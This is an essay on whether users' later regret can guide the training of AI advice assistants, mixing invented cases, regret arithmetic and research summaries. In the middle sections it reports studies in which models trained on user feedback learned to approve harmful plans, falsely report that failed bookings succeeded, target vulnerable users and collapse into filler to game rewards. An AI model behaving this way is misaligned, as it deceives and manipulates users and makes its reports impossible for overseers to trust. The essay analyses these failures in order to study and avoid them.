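How a user feels the same evening reveals little about whether a chatbot's reply helped. In an invented example, one woman feels guilty because she rested on Sunday when she could have been working, and another because she has been unfaithful and her partner doesn't know. A chatbot tells each of them to be kinder to herself, and both go to bed feeling better. The first woman probably had nothing to correct, so the comfort did her good. The second might have been better served by questions about why it happened and what her partner would want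 to know, although she would have gone to bed feeling worse.

Long use may also change who people think is responsible for their choices. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 114 conversations donated by 110 adults from Replika and Character.AI, two apps on which people form relationships with chatbots. They found signs of emotional overreliance in 63.2% of the conversations, but in only 9.8% of the users' messages. These signs included dependency, repeated requests for support and less confidence in one's own judgement. They found observable harm to the user or the user's relationships in 12 conversations (10.5%).

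Nguyen and colleagues say that overreliance did not always lead to harm. But overreliance could make regret a worse guide to harm. A woman who asks a chatbot whether to leave her husband may regret the decision less, whether or not it was right, like an investor who leaves the choice to an adviser. Claude's users who wrote "you made me do stupid things" did feel regret after handing over a decision, but they blamed Claude at least in part.

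Of the 303 users in the original survey, 167 agreed to share their chats. They may not have been typical, because users with the most painful chats may have kept them private.

Randomised trials avoid some of these problems because the researchers decide who uses the assistant and how. Sharma and colleagues cite two 2025 trials of sustained use, by Kirk and colleagues and by Luettgau and colleagues, neither of which found a discernible long-term benefit to psychosocial health or well-being. According to the title of the second paper, people "readily follow personal advice from AI". If people act on the advice and feel no better, their trust in it may be too high. But a lack of benefit doesn't show that the advice did harm. Well-being is also a poor substitute for regret, since someone who takes good advice to end a bad relationship may be lonely for a year without regretting it.

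Volpato and colleagues mention another study, in which people who talked to ChatGPT more than the experiment required reported socialising less and depending more on the chatbot. They chose to spend the extra time, so they may have been lonelier to begin with.

### When no regret means little

Users' silence is reassuring only when most people who are harmed would notice and say so. Suppose 1,000 people follow an assistant's advice and it harms 100 of them. If only five of the 100 come back to say they regret it, 95 of the 995 silent users were harmed. That is about 9.5%, barely lower than the 10% among all users. If 80 of the 100 had come back, only 20 of the 920 silent users, or about 2%, would have been harmed.

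Regret could be missing from the Claude conversations for many reasons. People might return to a different chat, or not return at all. They might blame themselves, or not yet know how things had turned out. Those with false beliefs might never find out that they were wrong. Sharma and colleagues therefore warn that a lack of signs of regret in a conversation does not mean that nothing went wrong. They found no one in the December sample who had regretted adopting Claude's moral judgements, but they do not treat this as evidence that nobody had.

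A survey that asked every user about regret a few months later would reach people who never went back to complain. It would still miss those who had not discovered their mistake, and it could miss those who had grown attached to its results, like the young mother in Harman's example. A man who left his wife because an assistant called her a narcissist may be happily remarried and regret nothing, even if the description was false.

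His first wife might answer differently, but a survey of users would not include her. It would also leave out the other people in the quarrels that users discussed in Cheng and colleagues' live chat. If an assistant persuades someone that she has nothing to apologise for, she may feel no regret, and the loss may fall mainly on the friend who never hears from her.

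## What happens if an assistant is rewarded for low reported regret

If a developer surveys users about regret a few months after they sought advice, then trains the assistant to favor replies followed by low regret, the training will reward some replies that helped people choose well and some that persuaded them they had nothing to regret.

### Six ways reported regret can fall

In an invented example, Priya agrees to an extra project at work without asking how long it will take, and ends up working through her son's birthday. She tells an assistant about it. The regret the developer records could then decrease in six ways.

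| How regret falls | What happens | Does it help Priya? |
|---|---|---|
| Better choices | She asks about the deadline before agreeing to the next project | Yes |
| Repair | She gives her son a party the following weekend | Yes, and it helps him too |
| Acceptance | She stops going over the birthday at night | Yes, if she keeps the lesson |
| Excuses | The assistant tells her, wrongly, that she could not have refused | She feels better but may do it again |
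| Hidden foregone options | She never hears that a colleague turned down the same project without any trouble | Seldom, because she will face the choice again |
| Not being asked | She stops using the assistant, and the survey goes only to current users | No |

An excuse is probably the easiest of these for an assistant to produce, because it takes one sentence, while a better choice depends on what Priya says to her boss weeks later. If both lower her reported regret by the same amount, the assistant is likely to learn to make excuses first. But if her boss really had given her no choice, telling her so would be useful, so a developer can't solve the problem by banning reassurance.

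Average reported regret can fall when unhappy users leave, even if the assistant hasn't helped anyone. If nine users rate their regret at 2 and one rates it at 9, the average is 2.7. If the user who gave the 9 leaves, the average falls to 2.

People sometimes avoid finding out how the option they rejected would have turned out. In Reb and Connolly's *Myopic regret avoidance* (2009), people chose repeatedly between uncertain sums of money. Those prompted to think about regret over outcomes tended to decline feedback, learned the task slowly or not at all, and performed poorly. Those prompted to think about regret over unjustified decisions tended to accept feedback, learned faster and performed better. In a final experiment, where there was nothing to learn, the second group declined feedback more often than the first. Thinking about whether a decision was justified therefore seems to have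 made people seek information when it was useful rather than whenever it was available. An assistant that kept users from learning about the other option would encourage the first group's habit of avoiding feedback.

However, learning about the option not chosen can mislead people. *You don't want to know what you're missing* reports that information about forgone rewards pushed people towards options with larger immediate rewards and away from options that were better in the long run. Similarly, someone training for a race may not benefit from hearing every evening that staying home would have been more pleasant.

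### When a longer horizon helps

Priya's boss will offer her other projects. Suppose a candid assistant tells her that she could have asked about the deadline. This leaves her regret at 6 out of 10 and gives her a 30% chance of repeating the mistake each time the choice returns. A reassuring assistant tells her that she could not have refused, which leaves her regret at 3 and the chance of a repeat at 60%. If each repeat brings as much regret as the first mistake, her expected total over n further choices is:

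candid: 6 + (0.3 × 6)n = 6 + 1.8n

reassuring: 3 + (0.6 × 3)n = 3 + 1.8n

The reassuring assistant scores 3 points better no matter how long the developer keeps asking. Priya repeats the mistake twice as often but reports half as much regret each time.

If reassurance lowers her regret only to 4, its total becomes 4 + 2.4n. That is still lower than candour's total after three further choices (11.2 against 11.4), but higher from the fourth onward.

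| | No further choices | 4 further choices | 10 further choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total regret, candid | 6 | 13.2 | 24 |
| Total regret, reassured to 3 | 3 | 10.2 | 21 |
| Total regret, reassured to 4 | 4 | 13.6 | 28 |
| Mistakes, candid | 1 | 2.2 | 4 |
| Mistakes, reassured | 1 | 3.4 | 7 |

Each further choice adds to the total the chance of a repeat multiplied by the regret a repeat brings. A longer horizon therefore favours candour only if this product is larger for the reassuring assistant. With these chances, reassurance must leave her regret above 3 for that to happen. If reassurance lowered her regret to 2, the reassuring assistant's total would be 2 + 1.2n, and its lead would grow with every further choice.

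Candour can score worse even when reassurance lowers Priya's regret only to 4. Developers often discount later results, so suppose each further choice counts for three quarters as much as the one before. All future choices then count for 0.75 + 0.56 + 0.42 + …, which adds up to 3. Total reported regret is 11.4 with candour and 11.2 with reassurance, so candour scores worse however many choices follow. The same is true if Priya fails to notice half of the mistakes she makes after being reassured, since the total for reassurance is then 4 + 1.2n.

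The example assumes that repeated mistakes hurt no more than the first. A third missed birthday might hurt much more, which would favour candour. But measuring regret over a longer period helps only if repeated mistakes still raise reported regret, and reassurance can prevent that.

*Position* (2026) argues that developers should optimise language models for users' well-being, and attributes sycophancy partly to training for short-term approval. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should train for long-term well-being rather than satisfaction in the moment. It cites a year-long study of cancer specialists whose use of AI made them more productive at first but gradually eroded their expertise. Reported regret could miss that kind of harm even after a year, because a doctor whose skills fade slowly may have no particular decision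 to regret.

### What models learned from users' reactions

None of the training experiments here rewarded low reported regret. Several rewarded approval, which a model can also raise without helping anyone.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on feedback from users simulated by a second language model. The simulated users asked for emotional support, help with a booking, advice about a risky choice, or views on politics. Before training, Llama behaved well in almost every setting, but within a few rounds it learned to win good ratings by approving of harmful plans and agreeing with extreme opinions.

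In the booking task, the booking tool always failed, but the simulated user could not see this. The user tended to give bad feedback when the model mentioned an error, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. A survey after the missed flight would reveal the false report, so later regret would be a better target here than immediate approval. When the researchers filtered out conversations that another model judged harmful, the trained model learned instead to make users doubt whether they should travel, and those users would have no failed booking to regret.

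Harm can also be too rare to show in an average. In one version of the emotional-support task, 2% of the simulated users would reward harmful replies. The model learned to recognise these users and gave almost everyone else appropriate advice. Even if those 2% later rated their regret at 10 while everyone else rated it at 3, the average would rise only from 3 to 3.14.

Williams and colleagues also tried mixing standard safety data into the training. This reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly, even when safety data made up three quarters of the total, but it improved the model's scores on safety tests. They did not test any of this on real users, and they admit that some of the simulated feedback was unrealistic. They tried training over conversations of up to ten steps, but the training was too unstable to show whether a longer horizon makes manipulation worse.

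*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained its chatbot using the hearts that people can add to its replies. Users add one to only about 0.1% of messages, so the researchers trained a separate model to predict which replies would get one, then rewarded the chatbot for high predictions as well as for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, hearts rose by 9.7% when the researchers gave the predictions a small weight and by 28% with a larger weight.

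The chatbot's tone became more cheerful, and its helpfulness and safety scores fell somewhat. When training put too much weight on hearts, the chatbot began ending replies with phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!" The predictions also sometimes counted against justified refusals, because users seldom send a heart when a chatbot turns them down. The experiment shows how easily training can raise a rating through a change that has little to do with the quality of the advice, though it doesn't show that users were worse off.

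### Fewer signs of distress

A study of Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, comes closer to rewarding low regret, because it measured signs of distress. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Slingshot AI, used simulated users to compare ten ways of scoring Ash's replies.

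When Zhu and colleagues rewarded a chatbot only for agreement from the user, the share of messages showing signs of distress was 2.9 percentage points lower. But the messages were also 2.4 words shorter on average, and fewer showed new insight. The researchers conclude that the simulated users were disclosing less, not faring better. When they rewarded signs of therapeutic progress instead, users wrote more and showed more insight, but also expressed more distress. A developer who wanted only to reduce expressed distress would have picked the first chatbot.

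The largest fall in distress, 5.2 points, came from a version whose replies had collapsed into repeated filler. Its simulated users wrote much less, so there was less text in which distress could appear.

Zhu and colleagues therefore combined 26 signals, such as insight, appreciation and complaints, into one score and used it to train a version for real users. In a three-week trial with about 6,700 users in each group, the share of users who came back after a week was 2.6 percentage points higher with the new version. Its users also showed more insight and positive feeling. Using several signals seems to make the easiest tricks less rewarding. But the trial didn't measure regret or symptoms of depression, and people can return to a chatbot that isn't helping them.

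### Judging advice after the outcome

Another approach is to wait until the user knows how things turned out. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) simulates the outcome, because waiting for real consequences is slow and sometimes unethical. In its main test, a chatbot helps a shopper, played by a language model, choose between three products. The chatbot can see every product's features, but the shopper has to ask. The shopper decides what to buy and, in ordinary training, rates the conversation immediately. In hindsight training, the shopper first learns something about the result, such as whether the television has the 8K screen they needed.

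A shopper's immediate rating depends on what they expect, and the chatbot can raise those expectations by exaggerating. Exaggerating helps the chatbot much less if the shopper checks the product before giving a rating. Liang and colleagues argue that this holds even if the simulated outcomes are sometimes wrong, as long as those outcomes don't depend on what the chatbot said.

Purchases scored from −1 for a product without the required feature up to 1 for the cheapest suitable one, and buying nothing scored 0. Someone who paid £500 when a suitable television cost £400 would score 0.8. Satisfaction rose under both ordinary and hindsight training, but the purchase score fell below zero under ordinary training and rose under hindsight training.

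Liang and colleagues then tested the two kinds of chatbot on 200 people recruited online. Each person had a shopping requirement, rated the chatbot, found out whether any product they had bought met the requirement, and rated the chatbot again. Buyers could then return the product, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
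| Rating before the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Purchase score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally before they knew the result, but the regret rates differed widely. This is the best evidence here for asking about regret instead of satisfaction. The study also resembles the experiment in which children saw inside the other box, because everyone who bought something learned a clear fact about their purchase.

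However, people who bought nothing did not learn anything more. A chatbot that talked everyone out of buying would have had a regret rate of zero, and its purchase score of 0 would still have beaten the first chatbot's. The better chatbot's average of 0.43 required many good purchases, so it did not succeed this way. But a developer who rewarded only a low return rate would have given it an incentive to talk people out of buying.

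Hindsight may also work less well for a quarrel than for a television, because a model can simulate whether a screen is 8K more reliably than how a sister will take an apology. Liang and colleagues accept that some situations are too complicated for a simple simulation. Even with hindsight, the assistant can still affect how people interpret an outcome. For example, Priya knows that she missed the birthday, but she can still believe that she could not have refused the project.

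### Preventing the mistake

Some systems try to predict regret before a person acts. In *Before You Scroll Again*, Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues (2026) studied 21 people, mostly undergraduates, for a week. After using a social media app, participants rated how much they regretted the session, giving 1,445 ratings. The researchers then tested whether information available before a session, such as the time of day, earlier screen time and smartwatch readings, could predict which sessions a person would regret more than usual.

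Given one session of each kind, the model ranked the more regretted one higher about 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The smartwatch data added little to the phone data. The model worked much better for some people than for others, and reached the researchers' threshold of 70% for only 5 of 19 participants. The researchers tested it on a random 30% of each person's sessions, often from the same days as sessions it was trained on, so predicting regret on future days would probably be harder.

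Regret depended more on whether people exceeded the time they had intended to spend than on the total time they spent. This suggests asking people, before they open an app, what they want to do, though people who regretted a session may have misremembered their intentions.

Ahmed and colleagues did not test whether a warning would help, but they cite a field experiment in which a short delay before an app opened, with the option to turn back, cut openings by 57% over six weeks. Such a delay could prevent a wasted hour, whereas reassurance can only change how someone feels about it. However, counting openings doesn't show whether people used the time for something better.

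Other systems lower calculated regret, which involves no feeling. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) proposes two tests for apps that recommend places to go. Suppose a restaurant across town is worth 8 points to a user, but travel takes away 6, leaving 2. A café nearby is worth 6, and travel takes away 1, leaving 5. The restaurant passes the first test, which is whether the trip is likely to be worth making at all. It may fail the second, which limits calculated regret, here the café's 5 minus the restaurant's 2, or 3. If the limit is 1, the app should suggest somewhere else or make no suggestion.

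An app can't pass the second test by consoling a disappointed diner, because the diner's feelings afterwards aren't part of the calculation. But the app has to estimate what each place is worth to the user, and it will give bad advice if those estimates are wrong. Uğurel and Yabe tested the idea on simulated travellers because nobody can observe what a real user would have experienced without the recommendation.

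*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) trains language models using calculated regret, which is how far a step falls short of the best available continuation. People or other models compare pairs of answers, and training favours the steps with the least regret. Kim and colleagues report better results on mathematics problems and on tests of what people prefer. Nobody has to report regret, so training doesn't reward the model for soothing anyone afterwards. But the comparisons still determine what counts as best, so if people prefer flattering answers, those answers will have low calculated regret.

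### The case for lowering regret

Regret hurts, and people who keep going over their regrets tend to be more distressed. It also often misleads people, such as the blackjack players who regretted a correct decision. People can sometimes learn without it. For example, asking children who felt no regret what was in the boxes led most of them to choose the better one. If an assistant can teach people the same lesson less painfully, there seems to be little reason for it to leave them in more pain than necessary.

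Priya's example supports this. Suppose an assistant comforts her honestly, which lowers her regret to 3, and also reminds her to ask about the deadline when the next project comes up, which keeps the chance of a repeat at 30%. Her expected total regret after n further choices is then 3 + 0.9n. After ten, she can expect four mistakes with either assistant, but 12 points of regret with this one and 24 with the candid one. Someone who still preferred the candid assistant would have to argue that the extra pain was worth something in itself.

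Some philosophers might argue this about the lorry driver. But if his regret is fitting, that is a better reason for an assistant to avoid calling his feelings a mistake than to withhold comfort.

Rewarding low regret doesn't reliably produce the assistant that comforts Priya and reminds her. A survey of Priya alone leaves out her son, and if the developer surveys her only once, before the next project, she reports 3 whether or not the assistant reminded her. Training then doesn't favour the reminder, and may remove it if it makes her feel slightly worse.

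### A version of the objective that survives

A developer can defend the aim of helping people make fewer mistakes they regret, with comfort as a second aim. The developer would rank replies by how often people repeated a mistake and how often they repaired the damage, and would use reduced pain only to break ties. By this standard, the assistant that comforts and reminds Priya comes first, the candid one second and the reassuring one last, no matter how many times the choice comes up again.

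This requires evidence other than her feelings. *Learning through Discernment* (2026), a study of a small language model that learns from its users, recommends trusting a user's verdict only when the user can check the result, and adding verified outcomes where they exist. It also suggests learning from later events, such as a returned product or a cancelled booking. These events are imperfect evidence too, because people keep bad purchases when returning them is a nuisance and cancel good bookings when they fall ill.

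The developer also has to avoid rewarding inaction. An assistant could prevent every repeat of Priya's mistake by persuading her to refuse all extra work, including a project that would have led to a promotion. Ahmed and colleagues cite research in which people regretted actions more in the short term and failures to act more in the long term. A survey after a few weeks would therefore tend to favour an assistant that told people to do nothing. The developer could compare the result with what the person would probably have done without the advice, and count missed good opportunities as well as mistakes.

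For choices that people make only once, such as whether to have an operation, the developer may have no repeats to count. The developer would then have to judge the advice by whether it was accurate and complete when the assistant gave it.

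## How to tell regret that guides learning from regret that marks a loss

Regret that guides learning points to something the person can do differently or repair, but the same event can also produce regret that marks a loss. Benjamin Franklin neglected to have his four-year-old son inoculated against smallpox, and the boy died of it. Connolly and Reb cite a biography in which Franklin, decades later, still could not think of him "without a sigh". A father could learn the lesson at once and have his other children inoculated, yet still regret the death for the rest of his life.

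In a 2017 essay on regret over past mistakes, the philosopher Carolyn Price starts from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between wistful regret, which is bitter-sweet and full of yearning, and "hot" regret, in which people mentally kick themselves. On her account, both kinds mark a loss, because people recognise that they have lost or passed up something they value. In hot regret, they also want to put things right by reversing the mistake, limiting its effects or making up for it.

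Price thinks this explains why near misses hurt so much. Someone who nearly reached a goal has some evidence that it was achievable and may still be, so it makes sense to keep trying. This reasoning works for a runner who misses a qualifying time by a second, but not for the blackjack players who saw that one more card would have won.

### Lesson, loss, both or neither

| | Something of value is gone | Nothing of value is gone |
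|---|---|---|
| There is a lesson | A man leaves his laptop on a train and loses a year of photographs that he never backed up | A woman cycles home in the dark without lights and arrives unhurt |
| There is no lesson | A patient loses the hearing in one ear after choosing the treatment best supported by the evidence | A tenant pines for a flat she turned down, which was no better than the one she took |

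The cyclist may never report regret, because people mostly question their choices after something goes wrong. Anyone who looks for lessons only in reported regret will therefore miss most lucky escapes.

The tenant's regret offers no lesson and marks no loss, but it may be common. PsyPost's *New psychology research uncovers a hidden source of regret* (2022) describes work by Daniel Feiler and Johannes Müller-Trede suggesting that people tend to overestimate the runner-up, the option they like second best out of many and reject. Suppose the tenant viewed ten flats that were all worth 6 out of 10. Her impressions were a little off, so she probably overrated the two she liked best, say at 8. After a winter in one of them she knows it is a 6, but she still remembers the other as an 8, so she regrets a two-point difference that never existed. She could learn to distrust her memory of the runner-up,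 but she has no reason to choose differently.

### Regret about the outcome, the option and the process

Connolly and Reb distinguish three kinds of regret, which differ in how likely they are to contain a lesson. Process regret ("I decided in a hurry") usually contains one, even if the treatment worked. Outcome regret ("I am still in pain from the surgery") records a loss and contains no lesson by itself. Option regret ("I chose the wrong treatment") may contain a lesson or only record a loss, so it needs the most checking.

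*When a Patient Regrets Having Undergone a Carefully and Jointly Considered Treatment* (Selby, Aquina and Pawlik, 2020) discusses a fictional patient, Ms S, who has early breast cancer. She can have the whole breast removed or have a smaller operation followed by five or six weeks of radiotherapy, with the same survival either way. She chooses the larger operation to avoid radiotherapy, recovers well, and then wishes she had kept her breast. The paper classifies this mainly as option regret, though she may also feel that she did not fully understand how the operation would change her appearance. If she did understand, she has lost something without deciding badly, but if she didn't, her surgeon can explain the change better to the next patient.

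Involving patients more in the decision does not reliably reduce regret. Selby and colleagues cite studies in which men with prostate cancer regretted the decision less when they had been less involved in it. But CancerNetwork reported on a 2022 study of men with localised prostate cancer in which higher scores for shared decision-making went with lower odds of regret (odds ratio 0.80). Connolly and Reb had allowed for both results, because involvement can make a choice easier to justify but also gives patients more to blame themselves for.

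### What questionnaires can separate

Joseph-Williams, Edwards and Elwyn (2011), in *The importance and complexity of regret in the measurement of 'good' decisions*, reviewed 32 articles, ten of which reported the development of a questionnaire on decision regret. They concluded that none of the questionnaires measured regret comprehensively. They searched for articles in 2008, but measurement is still a problem. *The relationship between life regrets and well-being* found little consistency in how researchers measure regrets about life in general.

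The Decision Regret Scale combines a statement about harm with statements about the choice into one score. *Reviewing next of kin regrets in surgical decision-making* describes a version for relatives that comes closer to separating regret about the option chosen from regret about how it was chosen, with statements such as "I wish she would have taken more time". But the developers of that version did not validate it.

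*The Regret Elements Scale* (Buchanan, Summerville and colleagues, 2016) seems to provide the closest thing to a validated test for telling lesson from loss. Five of its statements are about feeling, such as "I feel like kicking myself", and five are about the decision, such as "I should have decided differently". When 180 students rated a regret of their own, two separate scores fitted their answers much better than one, though the two were still substantially correlated (.67). The feeling score correlated weakly with general distress (.17) and the decision score did not clearly correlate with it (.07), but chance could explain the difference between those correlations.

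Buchanan and colleagues predicted that people with higher decision scores would perform better on related tasks, but they did not measure performance. They relied instead on a study of 63 students, in which those with higher decision scores tended to see the situation as fair and under their own control. They also warn against assuming that the feeling is harmful and the thought is useful.

The scale has no items about loss. The patient who lost the hearing in one ear could strongly agree with "I would have been better off had I decided differently" and get a high decision score without having anything to learn. There seems to be no validated questionnaire that scores regret that guides learning separately from regret that marks a loss, although a recent one may exist.

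Five proposed questions might do better. Researchers have used some of the measurements separately, but nobody appears to have tested all five questions together.

### Could the person have known better?

To separate a poor decision from bad luck, one person uses notes or messages from the time to list what the decision-maker knew before choosing and what they could easily have found out. Another person, who does not know the result, then judges which option looked best. For medical decisions, Selby and colleagues suggest checking whether the doctor explained the risks and alternatives, whether they discussed the possibility of regret, and whether the patient made up their own mind.

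Hindsight bias makes memory unreliable. A patient who has gone deaf in one ear may remember a routine mention of side effects as a clear warning. Notes from the time are more reliable, but they leave out questions that nobody thought to ask.

Asking people whether they made a mistake is different from asking how much regret they feel. Cullati, Cheval and colleagues (2017), in *Self-Rated Health and Sick Leave among Nurses and Physicians*, surveyed 775 hospital staff in Switzerland about their most important regret over a patient in the past five years. Only 46% of the doctors and 26% of the nurses thought they had made an error. In both professions, stronger regret was associated with poorer self-rated health, but believing one had made an error was not. Many people's most important regret at work is apparently not about a mistake of their own, though the survey's response rate was 22.5%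 and the study left out staff who reported no regrets.

Philosophers disagree about whether it makes sense to regret a good choice. In *Regret*, Lewis (2025) reviews a book by Paddy McQueen, who defines regret as a painful feeling of self-reproach for making a mistake. On that definition, a patient who chose well is wrong to feel regret. Richardson thinks regret can be fitting without a mistake, so on her account the patient's regret can be fitting even though there is no mistake to learn from. An assistant can stop looking for a mistake without settling this disagreement.

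### Can the person name a change?

An interviewer can ask the person, "If you were there again, knowing only what you knew then, what would you do differently?" Two judges can then score whether the answer names an action within the person's control and an occasion for it. "I'd wait until morning before replying to my sister when I'm angry" meets both criteria, while "I'd be a better sister" meets neither. The interviewer has to ask because people may have a lesson they haven't mentioned, like the players in the puzzle experiments by Mercier and colleagues.

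The answer can also be an excuse, as "I could have studied more" was for McCrea's students. The only way to find out is to check later whether the person did what they said they would. An answer can also be specific and sincere but wrong. "I'd take another card" easily passes this test, so we also have to check it against what the player knew when deciding.

### Will the choice return, or can the person repair the damage?

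To tell the two kinds of regret apart, we can ask the person when they expect to face the choice again, and ask whoever they harmed whether a repair would be welcome. Price's three kinds of amends can serve as prompts. The person may be able to cancel a purchase, apologise for an email, or find something else that makes up for what they lost.

People often give up on repair too soon. Shame can make a quarrel seem beyond mending, and a patient may not know that an operation is still possible. If any loosely similar future decision counted, too many regrets would qualify as guides to learning. A stricter rule would count only decisions that the person expects to face within a year and in which the same change would help. Attempts at repair can also do harm, since an apology to someone who has asked for no further contact may relieve the sender but hurt the recipient.

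### Does the loss show up anywhere else?

A hearing test, a bank statement or the other person's account can confirm a loss without relying on how anyone feels about it. Asking only about regret would miss many people who are unhappy with how things went. Connolly and Reb cite a study of 19 cancer patients who had learned from a genetic test that they carried an inherited risk. Eight of them thought the disadvantages of knowing outweighed the benefits, but only one regretted the test. In a study of women with silicone breast implants, 34% said they would now be completely unlikely to choose them, while 16% reported regrets, so at least half of the women who had turned against the implants did not report regret.

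Some losses leave no record, such as the loss of a friend's trust or of an afternoon with a parent. Others go unnoticed at first, as when a doctor's skills slowly fade. People may also blame a decision for a loss even though the decision did not leave them worse off overall. If the patient's other treatment option carried a 1 in 10 chance of death, the deafness is just as real, but the patient may well be better off for the choice they made.

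### Does the regret fade once the person has acted?

If a regret was prompting someone to apologize, it should weaken after the apology. Checking this requires asking the person several times, before and after the apology, how often the thought intrudes and how painful it is. Ranellucci measured these separately, with five statements about intrusion such as "I had trouble falling asleep because I couldn't stop thinking about the regret". But he surveyed the students only once, so he could not tell whether either faded.

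Regret that fades after an apology may have faded partly for other reasons. If regret falls from 7 to 3 in a month among people who apologise, and from 7 to 4 among similar people who have not apologised yet, the apology accounts for one point of the four-point drop. Regret can also fall because someone has found an excuse or stopped caring.

Recurring regret is even harder to interpret, because the person may not have finished putting things right, may be depressed, or may have lost something that will always matter to them. That Franklin still sighed over his son decades later does not mean he had failed to learn about smallpox.

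### Answers for the three people

The table applies these questions to the three people who each rated their regret at 7.

| | The cruel message | The lost hearing | The visit put off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could the person have known better? | Yes | No | Only if he had reason to think his father was ill |
| Can the person name a change? | Wait before replying when angry | Not about the choice | Perhaps, if he ignored a warning |
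| Will the choice return, or is repair possible? | Both | Neither | Not with his father |
| Is there other evidence of a loss? | Her sister's account | A hearing test | His father's death, but nothing records the missed visit |
| Should the regret fade after action? | Probably, if the apology goes well | There is no mistake to correct | There may be little he can do |

When a woman regrets sending her sister a cruel message, her regret guides learning and may also mark a loss, depending on how her sister took the message. If her sister never forgives her, the woman can learn all she can from the mistake and still regret it. If the woman apologises and feels better but sends another cruel message a month later, her relief was not evidence that she had learned.

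The patient's regret marks a loss. Telling the patient to "ask more questions next time" would imply a mistake the patient didn't make. If the records showed that the doctor had left out a safer treatment, there would be a lesson, but mainly for the doctor.

The son has lost the visit whether or not he made a mistake. Whether he was wrong to put it off for a month depends on what he knew about his father's health, which his rating does not record. A man of sixty in a country like Britain has roughly a 1 in 100 chance of dying within a year, so less than 1 in 1,000 in a given month. If his father seemed well, waiting a month was an ordinary decision that ended terribly. If his mother had phoned to say that his father was failing, the son made a mistake, and he can act sooner on the next such call. He may also have put off visits for years without any single month's delay looking unreasonable.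 Judging each delay separately would then miss the lesson, which is to put a date in the diary.

### What an assistant could record and say

No one has tested the following suggestions on users. With the person's permission, an assistant could keep separate entries for the planned change, the next occasion for it, any repair, and the loss, along with the evidence for each. It should be able to record "unknown", because a guess about the son's phone calls could later be mistaken for a fact. If someone consults the assistant before deciding, it could also save what they knew and why they made their choice, which would be the best protection against hindsight bias. People should be able to delete all of this, since someone else could use a list of their regrets to do them real harm.

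A developer who wants to improve the assistant also needs an entry on what the assistant contributed, because any lesson from that is for the developer, not the user.

Connolly and Reb suggest that researchers test whether offering a less painful comparison eases outcome regret, and whether offering a better justification eases option or process regret. Either could easily go wrong. Many patients would find a comparison like "At least you have the other ear" insulting, and an untrue justification would only be an excuse.

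Justifying a decision, even correctly, can fail to address a person's regret. When Ms S tells her surgeon that she wishes she had kept her breast, he replies that they made the decision well and that it had a good outcome. She agrees to talk again, wiping away a tear. His reply addressed whether they had made a mistake, but she may have been telling him about a loss. An assistant could acknowledge such a loss before discussing the decision.

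The assistant could ask the woman what she wants her sister to know, help her write an apology in her own words, and offer a reminder for the next quarrel. The patient might want to know about hearing aids or how to cope in noisy restaurants. The son may want to hear that it was not his fault, but the assistant should first ask what he knew about his father's health. If he had ignored a warning, the assistant could truthfully say that he did not expect his father to die, without telling him that he had done nothing wrong.

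### When to leave the regret alone

Asking about regret can cause it. *Unexpected Outcomes of Measuring Decision Regret* (Oman, Durand and colleagues, 2022) describes a study of decisions about breast cancer surgery in which questions about regret led a patient to feel it. One case does not show how often this happens, but a developer who sends every user a monthly regret survey should expect to upset some people who had been getting on with their lives. When a factual question would do, such as whether the person returned the television or spoke to their sister, it is probably safer.

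An assistant should usually stop looking for lessons once the person has learned what there is to learn, has made whatever repair is possible, and isn't asking for help with the feeling. Someone who can't sleep or feels hopeless may still need a doctor or a counsellor, whether or not their regret is fitting, and the assistant should suggest one. But if the patient mentions, a year after the treatment, that music doesn't sound the same with one ear, the assistant can say that this is a real loss without bringing up the decision.
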